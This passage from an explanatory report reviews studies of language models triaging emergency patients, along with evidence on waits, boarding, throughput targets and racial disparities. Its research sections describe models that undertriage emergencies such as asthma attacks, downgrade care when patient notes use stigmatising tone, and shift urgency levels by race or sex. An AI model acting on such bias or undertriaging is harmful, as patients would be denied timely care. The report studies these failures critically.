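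Those are the worst results for any model and hospital, but they are still large. If a model initially picked correctly in 70 of 100 pairs and the detail never corrected a mistake, nine or ten reversals would bring it down to about 60, and it would lose about half of its advantage over guessing.

Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatising versions of the same kind of detail. The stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The paired phrases differ in content as well as tone, so the gap may not reflect tone alone. One pair compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin today is at risk of an overdose or a bloodstream infection, so on medical grounds the second phrase should if anything move the patient up. In another pair, the neutral phrase is "established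 patient with multiple chronic conditions" and the stigmatising one is "17 visits in the past 12 months". The neutral phrase mentions illness, itself a reason to go first, which could explain part of the gap.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, came closer to changing only the tone. They wrote one case each of sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then swapped in up to 21 phrases that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, leaving the vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. A patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version is "insisting" on it in the stigmatising one. All nine models tended to recommend less intensive treatment for the stigmatising version. A single sentence produced a significant shift, more sentences produced a bigger one, and expressions of doubt had the largest effect. Changing the patient's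 name, age, sex or race had far less effect.

Huang and colleagues measured treatment rather than place in the queue, and scored more treatment as better. For the knee, a model got full marks for ordering both a scan and a surgical referral and half marks for either one. For sickle cell pain, it got full marks for 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, and half marks for 1 mg. Some patients would be better off with less treatment, but the illness was the same in both versions, so there was no medical reason for tone to affect the choice. By contrast, Jarrett's experiment shows which patients lose out but does not separate tone from fact.

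Huang and colleagues ran their main test with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. When they turned it up in the most affected models, the bias shrank but did not disappear. Asking a model to rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding reduced it less, apparently because the models were poor at identifying the phrases that biased their decisions.

Chatbots seem to be good at recognising emergencies that are themselves psychiatric. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on messages written as if from people with problems such as psychosis, suicidality and eating disorders, or from their relatives. The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by one level. Across all levels of urgency they made 786 errors, and 763 of these overstated the urgency. So a person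 in a psychiatric crisis will probably be told to get help fast. But a psychiatric history in the record of someone with chest pain may make the symptoms seem less urgent, because it supplies a harmless explanation for them. Doctors make the same mistake, which is known as diagnostic overshadowing.

### Swapping race and sex

Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from adding a patient's race, language or insurance status. Other researchers have found large effects of race, so the results seem at first to conflict.

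Lee and colleagues started with 205 real patients from the same Boston hospital. They made 12 versions of each record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and had seven models assign an ESI level to each. After they dropped the records with the least information, 2,280 versions remained. Five of the seven models gave significantly different levels by race. GPT-4o mini had the widest gap, with an average level of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for White men. It therefore rated White men about two-thirds of a level less urgent for the same symptoms.

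Lee and colleagues found that White men had the lowest priority, or tied for the lowest, in three of the seven models, although they write that White men were consistently lowest in all of them. In GPT-4o, American Indian patients had the lowest priority. In Gemini 2.0 Flash, White men had the second-highest priority of the 12 groups, though the differences in that model were small enough to be chance.

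Three models also treated the sexes differently, all rating women as more urgent. The French models that Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained on nurses' decisions rated men as more urgent, which is some evidence that a general model's priorities don't come from copying clinicians. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is safety tuning, in which developers train a model not to disadvantage minorities and may overcorrect, but they could not test this because the models' training is secret.

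A later experiment had a similar result on race. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes *Disparity Laundering*, a paper by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang. They built 20 teams from five open-weight models and four ways of conferring, and gave each team the case of a 47-year-old man with chest pain, with and without the word "Black". In 57 of 60 runs, the team rated the patient as more urgent when he was described as Black. In the other three, the word made no difference.

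### Changed answers and worse answers

Researchers can swap a word in a record to see whether a model's answer changes, but they need a standard for the correct answer to tell whether the change made it worse.

Lee and colleagues assume that patients with the same symptoms and vital signs should get the same level regardless of race or sex, because the ESI's rules mention neither. This is mostly right for race but, as they acknowledge, can fail for sex. For example, a model would pass the test if it gave level 3 to both a woman with signs of an ectopic pregnancy and a man with the same symptoms and vital signs, but that level would endanger the woman.

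Where the assumption holds, a difference between two answers means that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Suppose a model puts a White man at level 3 and an otherwise identical Black man at level 2. If the illness belongs at level 2, the model has undertriaged the White man. If it belongs at level 3, the model has overtriaged the Black man, which harms the patients he is placed ahead of.

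A model can also undertriage many patients without treating groups differently. OpenAI's o3-mini showed no significant difference by race or sex, yet it gave 43% of patients in the 1,000 Boston records a less urgent level than the nurse did, compared with 32% for GPT-4o with the same plain prompt. Even when a correction narrows a gap between groups, it is hard to judge whether triage has improved. With a plain prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet gave men an average level of 2.95 and women 2.68. When Lee and colleagues had it reason through triage guidelines, the averages became 3.09 and 3.07. The gap nearly vanished, mainly because women were moved to a less urgent level. If their original levels were correct, the model now undertriages them.

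This may explain much of the conflict between findings on race. If a model moves Black patients up, a swap test will count that as bias. In Jarrett's design, as Alexander describes it, the detail is added to the summary of the patient who later deteriorates, so moving that patient up does no harm. To see whether anyone loses out, researchers would have to add the word "Black" to the summary of the patient who stays well and check whether the model then ranks him above the patient who deteriorates. The studies also used different models. Lee's were older, and race had little effect on the newer models in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

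Outcome-based tests also have a weakness, because the researchers know who deteriorated but insert the detail themselves. Suppose that among patients who look equally ill, real frequent attenders deteriorate half as often as everyone else. A model that ranked them lower would then usually be right. But if researchers add the label to a patient they already know got worse, the same adjustment can only make the ranking worse. It seems unlikely that frequent attenders are that safe, since many of them must have the chronic illnesses that nurses already underrate in the Kaiser audit, but the reversal rate alone cannot rule it out. Researchers would need to check how the model ranks people who really do come in often.

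*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 personal details in emergency records, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. For some details, both versions shifted the model's estimate of severity. As with the edited French records, the model may be reacting more to the altered text than to anything about the patient.

### ChatGPT Health

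Chatbots also advise people who have not yet reached a queue. If one tells a patient who needs emergency care to see a doctor in a day or two, the patient may never go to the emergency department, where a triage nurse could correct the mistake.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it with 960 prompts for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results and vital signs, and varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark such as false reassurance. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.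 Three doctors had decided on the right answers beforehand. According to the study log, the tool ran on GPT-5 mini.

In the finding that made the news, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). All 64 responses came from two scenarios.

| Emergency | Responses | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 32 | 5 |
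| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The researchers added the four emergencies in the last row during peer review, and the 52% rate excludes them. Including them would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote. A reviewer pointed out that the many variations hardly changed the answers, so the test was much smaller than the 960 prompts suggest. In another 12 scenarios, including appendicitis and a bleeding ulcer, the doctors accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours, so the slower answer could not count as a miss.

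A handful of scenarios suggest that the patients language models are most likely to place too low are those who are getting worse without showing the textbook sign. In the asthma case, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, blood oxygen is low and carbon dioxide is raised, which suggests that the lungs are starting to fail. ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the psychiatric emergencies that chatbots missed, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots often identified that the person was deteriorating badly, but recommended less urgent care because there was no active suicidal intent or violence.

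Of the four variations, only the misleading remark had a statistically significant effect, and only in borderline cases, where the doctors accepted two neighbouring levels. In those cases, 32 of 240 answers (13.3%) shifted with the remark, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it. Of all 480 answers, 18 fell outside the range that the doctors accepted, and only 3 of those were not urgent enough. So at least 22 of the 40 shifts, counting those with and without the remark, ended at an acceptable level, and at most 3 were undertriage. In the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, the tool undertriaged slightly less often with the remark.

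Race and sex made no significant difference, but the test was too small to be very reassuring. In the clear-cut urgent cases, the tool undertriaged 19 of 112 Black patients and 16 of 112 patients whose race the prompt did not mention. The confidence interval for the Black patients' odds of being undertriaged runs from half to more than seven times the odds for the other group.

In a scenario where a suicidal patient had identified a method, ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. In six other scenarios with suicidal patients, it usually didn't display the message, and the cases in which it did were unpredictable.

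### Replies and retests

According to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, OpenAI answered that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model. One peer reviewer had raised a similar objection. The prompts told the tool to use only the information given, to choose one letter and not to ask questions, and real patients don't write like that. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their prompts were complete and well organised, so the tool would probably do no better with the messier messages real people send.

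Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested this by running the original cases through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used one version of each case, with two runs per model. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia. On the four emergency vignettes behind the 52% figure, the models undertriaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a letter, it was 21%.

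The worse results in the more natural format support Ramaswamy and colleagues less than they seem to, because all of those free-text misses recommended care on the same day. The four-level scale has no place for that advice, so the language models that scored the answers put it under "24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to check something, such as a symptom or a reading, and to go to the emergency department if it was bad. That advice could be fine in a conversation, but a test with only one message leaves no chance to follow it up. Some of the misses are probably real, though, because "later today" may still be too late for a failing asthma patient.

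The original 52% therefore looks like a poor guide to newer models, though they still make mistakes. All the misses with the original prompt came from the asthma case without test results. Claude Opus 4.6's answers also depended on the details when it was given 16 versions of that case and 16 of the ketoacidosis case without test results. It recommended emergency care in only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis versions, and did worse when the misleading remark was present. GPT-5.2 got all 32 right.

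These tests don't cover what happens when patients supply the facts themselves. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice by itself but was much less accurate when real people described the problem to it. Some people left out important information or misread the reply, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term. This would particularly disadvantage patients who cannot describe their symptoms well.

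### Real records and newer models

Tests on invented cases probably overstate the models' accuracy, because whoever writes a case has already picked out the facts that matter. GPT-4o chose the right level for 79% of the ESI handbook's practice cases in tests by Lee and colleagues, but it matched the nurses' level on only 57% of the Boston records. Nurses' mistakes must account for part of that gap. On Korean records where experts had reviewed the levels afterwards, it matched 52%, though most of its errors there assigned too much urgency.

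Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, compared 16 models on real emergency department records. The models tended to be overconfident, and their agreement with the reference triage levels ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital can therefore learn very little about a model it is considering buying from reading about "AI triage" in general.

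The models in the main studies are mostly recent, but only one of the studies judged them by what later happened to patients.

| Study | Models tested | Standard for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and colleagues | Three open-source models | The model passes over the patient who later deteriorated |
| Lee and colleagues (race and sex test) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B | The level changes with race or sex |
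| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 | Treatment becomes less intensive when the tone changes |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, running GPT-5 mini | The level differs from the one doctors agreed |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues (retest) | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The level differs from the one doctors agreed |
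| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 | The level differs from the one set for the case |

The newest models named here date from early 2026, and it would be risky to assume that the stronger ones released since then have fixed the problem. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four families. The newer Claude Sonnet recognised two more of the 28 psychiatric emergencies than the older one, and the newer Grok about one more. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5. The newer Gemini Pro missed one more emergency than the older version, even though its accuracy across all levels of urgency was 25 percentage points higher.

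## What happens when the goal is to keep patients moving?

Hospital managers are mostly accountable for the median wait, the average length of stay, and the share of patients who leave the department within four hours. These are measures of throughput, meaning how many patients a service processes in a given time. Throughput brings in money, but there are also serious medical reasons to pursue it. Patients who spend many hours in an emergency department die more often afterwards, and those hours far exceed the minutes of delay that a triage mistake usually causes.

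### Long waits and deaths

*Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (Office for National Statistics, 2025) covers 6.7 million people who visited a major English emergency department in 2021–22 and left it alive. It excludes the roughly 1.5% whom staff had triaged as needing immediate care. After adjustment for age, main complaint, existing illnesses and many other factors, the odds of dying within 30 days were 1.6 times as high for people who spent six hours in the department as for those who spent two, and 2.1 times as high for those who spent 12.

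Some of that must be because sicker people take longer to assess. Among people who came in with an eye complaint, the odds of death were 7.9 times as high at 12 hours as at two. Someone with blurred vision who is still there after 12 hours has probably turned out to have something worse, such as a stroke, since waiting is unlikely to make an eye problem that deadly.

Patients whom the hospital has decided to admit are a more uniform group, and many of them are waiting only for a bed on a ward, which emergency staff call boarding. Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department*, compared actual with expected deaths among 5.2 million people admitted through English emergency departments. Deaths rose steadily with time in the department from the fifth hour to the twelfth, and the researchers estimated one extra death for every 82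 patients who moved to a ward later than six to eight hours after arrival.

Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), in *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, studied boarding in three English departments. For each extra four hours that medical patients boarded, their odds of dying within 30 days were 8.4% higher and their stay on the ward was 8.6 hours longer. In a typical 25-bed department, having five extra boarders was also associated with other people waiting 8 minutes longer for an ambulance, in the category of calls that includes suspected strokes and heart attacks.

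Medical patients in that study boarded for an average of 6.2 hours. In the Kaiser audits, undertriage delayed patients with high-acuity needs by an average of 8 minutes. For a patient who will need admission, a free ward bed may matter more than the right triage level.

In a draft statement, the Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians (2026) cites other emergency medicine bodies that blame overcrowding mainly on a shortage of inpatient beds. Howlett and colleagues argue that boarding helps cause the shortage, because patients who board then stay longer. They imagine a hospital that admits 33 medical patients a day from its emergency department. If boarding lengthens each stay by 13 hours, the extra hours fill about 18 beds, nearly enough for the 20 patients who are typically waiting. In this example, admitting one extra patient a day for three weeks would clear the backlog permanently.

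The argument holds only if boarding *causes* the longer stays. Olson, Fessehaie and colleagues (2025), in *Waiting for a hospital bed*, found that patients at two Boston hospitals who needed infection precautions had 1.8 times the odds of boarding for four hours or more. These patients may well stay longer on the ward for reasons unrelated to the wait.

Boarding does not always mean waiting for treatment, either. According to HealthDay's *ED Boarding Time Varies Considerably Across Hospitals* (2026), 53.6% of 492,135 patients admitted to general medical services in 17 American health systems boarded for at least four hours. But only 23% of boarders waited that long for the inpatient team to take over their care, as the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Waiting for a bed, but not for care* reports. A hospital that timed only the move to a ward would not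 detect this difference. Timing is about to matter more in the United States, where the agency that runs Medicare finalised a measure of emergency care access and timeliness in November 2025, according to Hoodline's *Trapped on the Gurney* (2026).

### England's four-hour target

If long waits kill, forcing hospitals to shorten them should save lives. England has tried this since 2004, when the government began requiring hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the target to 95% in late 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who exceeded four hours, roughly twice what it earned from an average visit. Some managers lost their jobs over poor figures.

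The four-hour target applied to every hospital at once, so there was no control group. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) instead estimates the target's effect from the distribution of visit lengths. In 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013, a conspicuous number of patients left the department just before the four-hour mark. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to visits under three hours or over six hours and forty minutes, used it to estimate what would have happened in between without the target, and compared that with what happened. By this estimate, the target saved 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and 59 minutes for those it moved from over the limit to under it. Mortality among the affected patients was 14% lower within 30 days and 3% lower after a year.

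Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The extra admissions used hardly any ward resources, which suggests that doctors admitted some people just to end their measured wait. Gruber and colleagues attribute the lives saved to the shorter waits rather than to the extra admissions. The drop in mortality and the time saved both varied with how ill patients were, but the drop in mortality did not vary with how full the wards were, which affected admissions. Most of the drop came in conditions known to benefit from fast treatment. Writing for VoxEU, the researchers accept that this comparison between groups is not causal.

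The 14% depends on two assumptions. One is that the patients whom staff hurried out before four hours were typical of those who would have stayed longer. If staff had picked healthier patients, that alone would make deaths just before the limit look low. The researchers checked age and other characteristics and found little difference.

The other assumption is that hurrying these patients took no care away from anyone else. The method treats everyone who left within three hours as unaffected. If a doctor kept a sick new arrival waiting to clear someone who had been there for three hours fifty minutes, and the new arrival still left within three hours, the harm would not appear in the estimate. Gruber and colleagues present evidence against this kind of shifting, but it is the main way a target could hurt people, so a method that has to assume it doesn't happen can't fully settle the question.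 Still, the best available evidence on a throughput target favours the target.

### A quick patient and a dangerous one

One doctor is free and two patients are waiting. The first has a cut that will take 10 minutes to stitch. The second has chest pain that could come from a tear in the aorta, and will take 60 minutes to assess and treat. Suppose each minute of waiting does 1 unit of harm to the first patient and 20 units to the second.

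| Who goes first | Wait for the cut | Wait for the chest pain | Average wait | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cut | 0 min | 10 min | 5 min | 200 |
| The chest pain | 60 min | 0 min | 30 min | 60 |

Treating the patient with the cut first shortens the average wait by 25 minutes but more than triples the harm. The average wait is always lowest when the doctor treats the quickest cases first, however urgent the others are, because a minute of waiting counts the same for every patient. Treatment time should affect the decision, but it shouldn't be the only factor. If each minute of waiting harmed the patient with chest pain only five times as much as the patient with the cut, treating the cut first would also do slightly less harm (50 units against 60).

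The damage gets worse in a busy department. If a new patient with a ten-minute problem arrives every ten minutes, a doctor who always takes the shortest job never reaches the patient whose chest pain would take longer to assess. The median wait stays at zero because one very long wait barely affects it.

In *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, Ding, Park and colleagues studied 186,000 visits to four departments around Vancouver and found no strong evidence that staff considered how long a patient's treatment would take. The researchers see this as a missed chance to run the departments better, and they are right when patients are equally urgent. But if an operator tuned software to reduce the average wait, it would favor patients who are quick to treat even when others were more urgent.

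A time limit distorts the order of treatment in a different way. Imagine three people waiting under a four-hour target: one with a sprain who has waited three hours and fifty minutes, one with worsening abdominal pain who has waited one hour, and one with pneumonia who has waited four and a half hours. A manager who counts only breaches of the target should have the sprain treated first. The patient with abdominal pain can wait three more hours before breaching, and the patient with pneumonia has already breached, so treating that patient now can't reduce the count.

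A similar pattern appears even without fines. The Canadian triage scale sets a target wait for each level, such as 15 minutes for level 2 and 30 for level 3. Ding and colleagues inferred from staff's choices how much each minute of waiting raised a patient's priority. Priority rose until roughly the target time and then, for most levels, stayed almost flat. A level 3 patient who had waited two hours therefore had little advantage over one who had waited for one. None of the four hospitals faced a penalty for missing the targets, but the results were public, which may have been enough to cause this pattern.

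### Fast tracks and queue jumping

Many departments treat patients who can be treated quickly in a separate area, the fast track, which has its own chairs and staff and so need not delay anyone else. Level 3 patients often wait longest for a regular bed, while those at levels 4 and 5 go to the fast track and leave sooner. Staff may therefore see an undertriaged patient earlier than they would have at the right level, but in an area set up for minor problems.

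*Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* (2022) reports an example from a hospital in St. Paul, Minnesota. The researchers matched 5,151 visits by Black patients with 7,179 by White patients on sex, age group, insurance type, arrival time, main complaint and whether their vital signs were normal. Nurses sent 22.6% of the Black patients and 18.5% of the White patients to the fast track. They put 59.8% of the Black patients and 67.0% of the White patients at level 3 or above. Yet the Black patients waited 3.5 minutes less on average, and those with chest pain waited 18 minutes less.

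Measured by waiting times alone, Black patients were doing slightly better. But physician assistants and nurse practitioners ran the fast track, while patients in the main department usually saw a doctor. The researchers suggest that the fast track may have made disparities worse. Their data can't show this, because they have no figures from before it opened in 2019 and did not check for missed diagnoses among its patients.

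Staff also depart from triage order. The usual rule is to take the most urgent patient first and, among equally urgent patients, whoever arrived earliest. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care* (Sangal, Su and colleagues, 2023) found that staff at two Yale emergency departments followed this rule for only 53% of 314,763 visits. In 28.8% of visits, staff passed over the patient at least once for someone less urgent, or for someone equally urgent who had arrived later.

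After adjustment for triage level and other factors, staff passed over Black and Hispanic patients about 5% more often than White patients, and Spanish speakers 6% more often than English speakers. They passed over patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, 11% more often than privately insured patients. These gaps are small, but they add to any bias in the triage levels. Sangal and colleagues found no significant differences among the 10,634 visits by the sickest arrivals, though with so few visits they could have missed gaps of this size.

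Many of the jumps must have had good reasons, such as a nurse noticing that a patient was getting worse. Others probably happened because staff favored patients they could treat quickly. A quarter of level 4 patients went ahead of somebody more urgent, compared with about 5% of level 3 patients. Some of that difference arises because level 4 patients have more people to overtake, and more of it would come from times when the only free space was a fast-track chair suited to minor cases.

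### Forecasting who will need a bed

Hospitals trying to keep patients moving mostly use AI to make forecasts. If a model could predict at triage which patients will be admitted, staff could request beds hours before a doctor makes the decision. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on about 1.8 million visits to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. For nearly 50,000 new visits, 574 triage nurses also answered yes or no to whether the patient would be admitted. The nurses identified 64.8% of admissions, and about 52.2% of their yes answers were correct. With a 30% probability cut-off for a yes, the model identified 70.8% of admissions, and about 60.6% of its yes predictions were correct.

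That is a modest improvement, and its value depends on how the hospital uses it. The table shows how the model performed at four cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Admissions flagged | Admissions missed | Flagged but not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,607 | 516 | 16,026 |
| 30% | 6,455 | 2,668 | 4,195 |
| 50% | 4,137 | 4,986 | 1,230 |
| 70% | 1,938 | 7,185 | 255 |

If the hospital held a bed for everyone above 30%, about four in ten of those beds would be held for people who turned out not to need one, while boarders who did need one lay in a corridor. Nover and colleagues warn about this themselves. A 70% threshold would waste few beds, but only a fifth of admitted patients would get one early.

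The hospital could instead add up the probabilities for everyone in the department and use the total to plan how many beds and nurses it will need that evening. An error about one patient then doesn't harm that patient, because the hospital doesn't use the forecast to decide who gets which bed.

Reserving beds for named patients also brings back the problem with the admission label. The Mount Sinai model uses race as an input, and across the full dataset the hospitals admitted 23% of White patients and 17% of Black patients. Adding race to Licoppe and colleagues' Boston model lowered Black patients' predicted chance of admission. If the same happens in New York, Black patients would get beds later than White patients with the same recorded signs. The main results give the model's errors only for all patients together, so we can't tell whether this happens.

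Nover and colleagues did not test the model in live use or measure any effect on beds. Mount Sinai planned to do that next, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*.

### What TriageGO is worth, and to whom

In their 2026 economic evaluation of TriageGO, Levin and colleagues estimated how higher throughput affected hospitals' finances. They studied the three departments where visits rose by 9.6% and the median stay fell by 19 minutes after the tool arrived. They measured visits and revenue, but estimated costs in two ways. Hospital accounting treats 70% of costs as fixed, since a department has to staff its beds even when they are empty. Public-policy accounting assigns the average cost to each extra visit.

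| | Before | After, hospital accounting | After, public-policy accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $138.3m | $153.7m | $153.7m |
| Costs | $130.3m | $133.2m | $144.8m |
| Operating margin | $8.0m | $20.6m | $8.9m |

The margin rose by $12.6 million under the first method and $0.9 million under the second. If the tool makes a full department 5% more efficient, a hospital breaks even paying $66.02 per visit for it under the first method and $4.69 under the second.

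Hospital accounting is reasonable for a hospital's own budget, but the $12.6 million still looks too high because it includes every extra visit, whether or not the tool made room for it. After adjusting for other factors, the earlier clinical study attributed only a 5% fall in length of stay to the tool. Levin and colleagues assume in their model that a full department can take 5% more visits if stays are 5% shorter. Replacing 9.6% with 5% in the same calculation gives a gain of about $5.6 million.

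The sum counts payments to the hospital, the hospital's costs, the number of visits and the length of stay, but not missed patients. If a nurse accepts a recommendation that is too low, and the patient goes home with the wrong diagnosis and returns the next day, the model records two paid visits. The model also leaves out the 3,925 visits in which the patient gave up or left before staff had decided what to do with them, though these are the patients a bad ranking is most likely to drive away.

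Levin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the patient's perspective, and say that shorter stays are good for patients too. That may be right, but even a small effect on deaths could be worth more than the gain they report. If a regulator valued a life at $10 million, two extra deaths in 89,259 visits would outweigh that gain, and two fewer would more than double it.

Danaher, whose subsidiaries sell the tool, paid for the evaluation, and four of the paper's eight authors have worked for Danaher companies. The model is public, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but the funding may help explain why the paper urges hospitals to use the method that gives the higher price.

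### Who loses when the hospital is full

When beds are plentiful, a mistake in the order in which patients are treated does little harm, because everyone gets care soon. The order matters more as a hospital fills, and some groups lose more than others.

In *Rationing by Race*, Singh and Venkataramani (2022) studied about 107,000 admissions to two large teaching hospitals in the south-eastern United States between 2015 and 2018. They sorted the admissions into ten bands by how many beds were occupied in the hour the patient arrived. Roughly 70 to 80% of beds were occupied in the emptiest band, and 91 to 95% in the fullest. Black patients died in hospital more often as the beds filled up, but White patients did not. In the fullest band, the adjusted death rate was about 2.2% for Black patients and 1.5% for White patients.

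Singh and Venkataramani estimate that 15% of the Black patients who died after arriving when the hospital was fullest would have lived if crowding had affected them as it affected White patients. (The extra risk they report, 0.52 percentage points on a death rate of 2.2%, would put the share closer to a quarter.) They checked whether the extra deaths occurred instead because the Black patients who came at busy times were sicker. The differences between Black and White patients in age, vital signs, existing illnesses and the notes written at arrival stayed about the same however full the hospital was.

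They think part of the explanation is the wait for a ward bed, which averaged more than two hours longer for Black patients. Black patients in poor health waited longer than White patients in good health at every level of crowding. When the hospitals were fullest, high-need and low-need patients waited about equally long, but the gap between Black and White patients remained.

"Need" here is a score based on 30 mostly chronic conditions. It predicts death in hospital well but is a poor guide to how urgently someone needs a bed. An otherwise healthy person with a burst appendix should go ahead of someone with well-controlled heart failure. The comparison of sick with healthy patients is therefore less damning than it sounds, though the finding that deaths rose does not depend on that comparison.

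Black patients who came in with chest pain or breathlessness were an exception and had no extra risk of death at busy times. Singh and Venkataramani suggest that staff have little doubt about what to do for such patients. That fits the Kaiser heart attack results, where a fixed protocol may have kept a low triage level from delaying the diagnosis.

Insurance may explain some of the racial gap in waiting. In Boston, Olson and colleagues found that Black patients had 9% higher odds than White patients of boarding for four hours or more, but the difference disappeared after they adjusted for insurance. Medicaid patients had much higher odds than privately insured patients. One possible reason the researchers give is that hospitals prioritize better-paying admissions, though they did not test this. If that is the cause, hospitals are already reordering the queue to earn more per bed, without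 any software.

### Where the saved minutes come from

Moving patients through faster serves need when it removes delays that help nobody, such as a bed standing empty while someone finds a porter or a blood test that nobody orders until a doctor is free. These delays hold up sicker and healthier patients alike, and removing them takes nothing from anyone. If crowding harms Black patients most, they may also gain most when it eases. But throughput takes priority over need when the time saved makes another patient wait longer or reduces the care someone gets, as when a doctor sees a patient with a cut before one with chest pain or a nurse sends a level 3 patient to the fast track.

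What a hospital does with the time it saves also matters. The departments that adopted TriageGO took in 9.6% more patients without more staff or space. Those patients presumably needed care too, so this was a benefit. But with 9.6% more visits and a median stay 6% shorter, the departments were probably about as full as before, with the same risks for patients who lose out when a department is full.

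These cases can look the same in an average. If the stays of level 4 patients fell by an hour while people with sepsis waited ten minutes longer for antibiotics, the median would look just as good. A hospital could start by splitting the 19 minutes by triage level, and then by whether the patient turned out to be seriously ill.

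## Should priority follow severity, risk or expected benefit?

To check whether seriously ill patients are waiting longer, a hospital has to decide what makes a patient's need serious. Clinical need has three common readings. Severity is how ill the patient is now. Risk is the chance of a bad outcome without prompt care. Expected benefit is how much prompt care lowers that chance:

expected benefit = P(bad outcome without prompt care) − P(bad outcome with prompt care).

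The table applies severity, risk and expected benefit to four invented patients. The bad outcome is death within 30 days, and prompt care means seeing a doctor now rather than in an hour. The severity column ranks patients by how ill they look and feel at triage.

| Patient | Severity | Risk if they wait | Risk if seen now | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last days of cancer, barely conscious | 1st | 90% | 89% | 1 point |
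| Kidney stone, in agony | 2nd | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 points |
| Heart failure, more breathless than usual | 3rd | 30% | 27% | 3 points |
| Fever during chemotherapy, feels fairly well | 4th | 20% | 8% | 12 points |

Ranking by severity puts the patient with a fever last. Ranking by risk keeps the cancer patient first but puts the patient with the kidney stone last. Ranking by benefit puts the patient with a fever first, because chemotherapy weakens the body's defences and early antibiotics can stop an otherwise fatal infection. If only one of the four could see a doctor within the hour, then over 1,000 such cases, always choosing the cancer patient would prevent 10 deaths, compared with 30 for the patient with heart failure and 120 for the patient with a fever.

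The patient with the kidney stone scores zero because the table counts only deaths. An hour of agony is nearly certain without prompt care and unlikely with it, so if that also counts as a bad outcome, this patient has a great deal to gain. A hospital that ranks patients by benefit still has to specify which harms it wants to prevent. The ESI has no single answer to this question because it mixes severity and risk, so either severe pain or high risk can put a patient at level 2.

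### What past records leave out

A model trained on past outcomes cannot cleanly estimate severity, risk or expected benefit, because past treatment hides some of the danger, as it did for the pneumonia patients who had asthma. If nurses sent most past patients with a fever during chemotherapy straight to a doctor, the model would score the next such patient closer to 8% than to 20%. It would then rank heart failure, at 27% or more, far above the fever, although the patient with the fever gains four times as much from being seen quickly.

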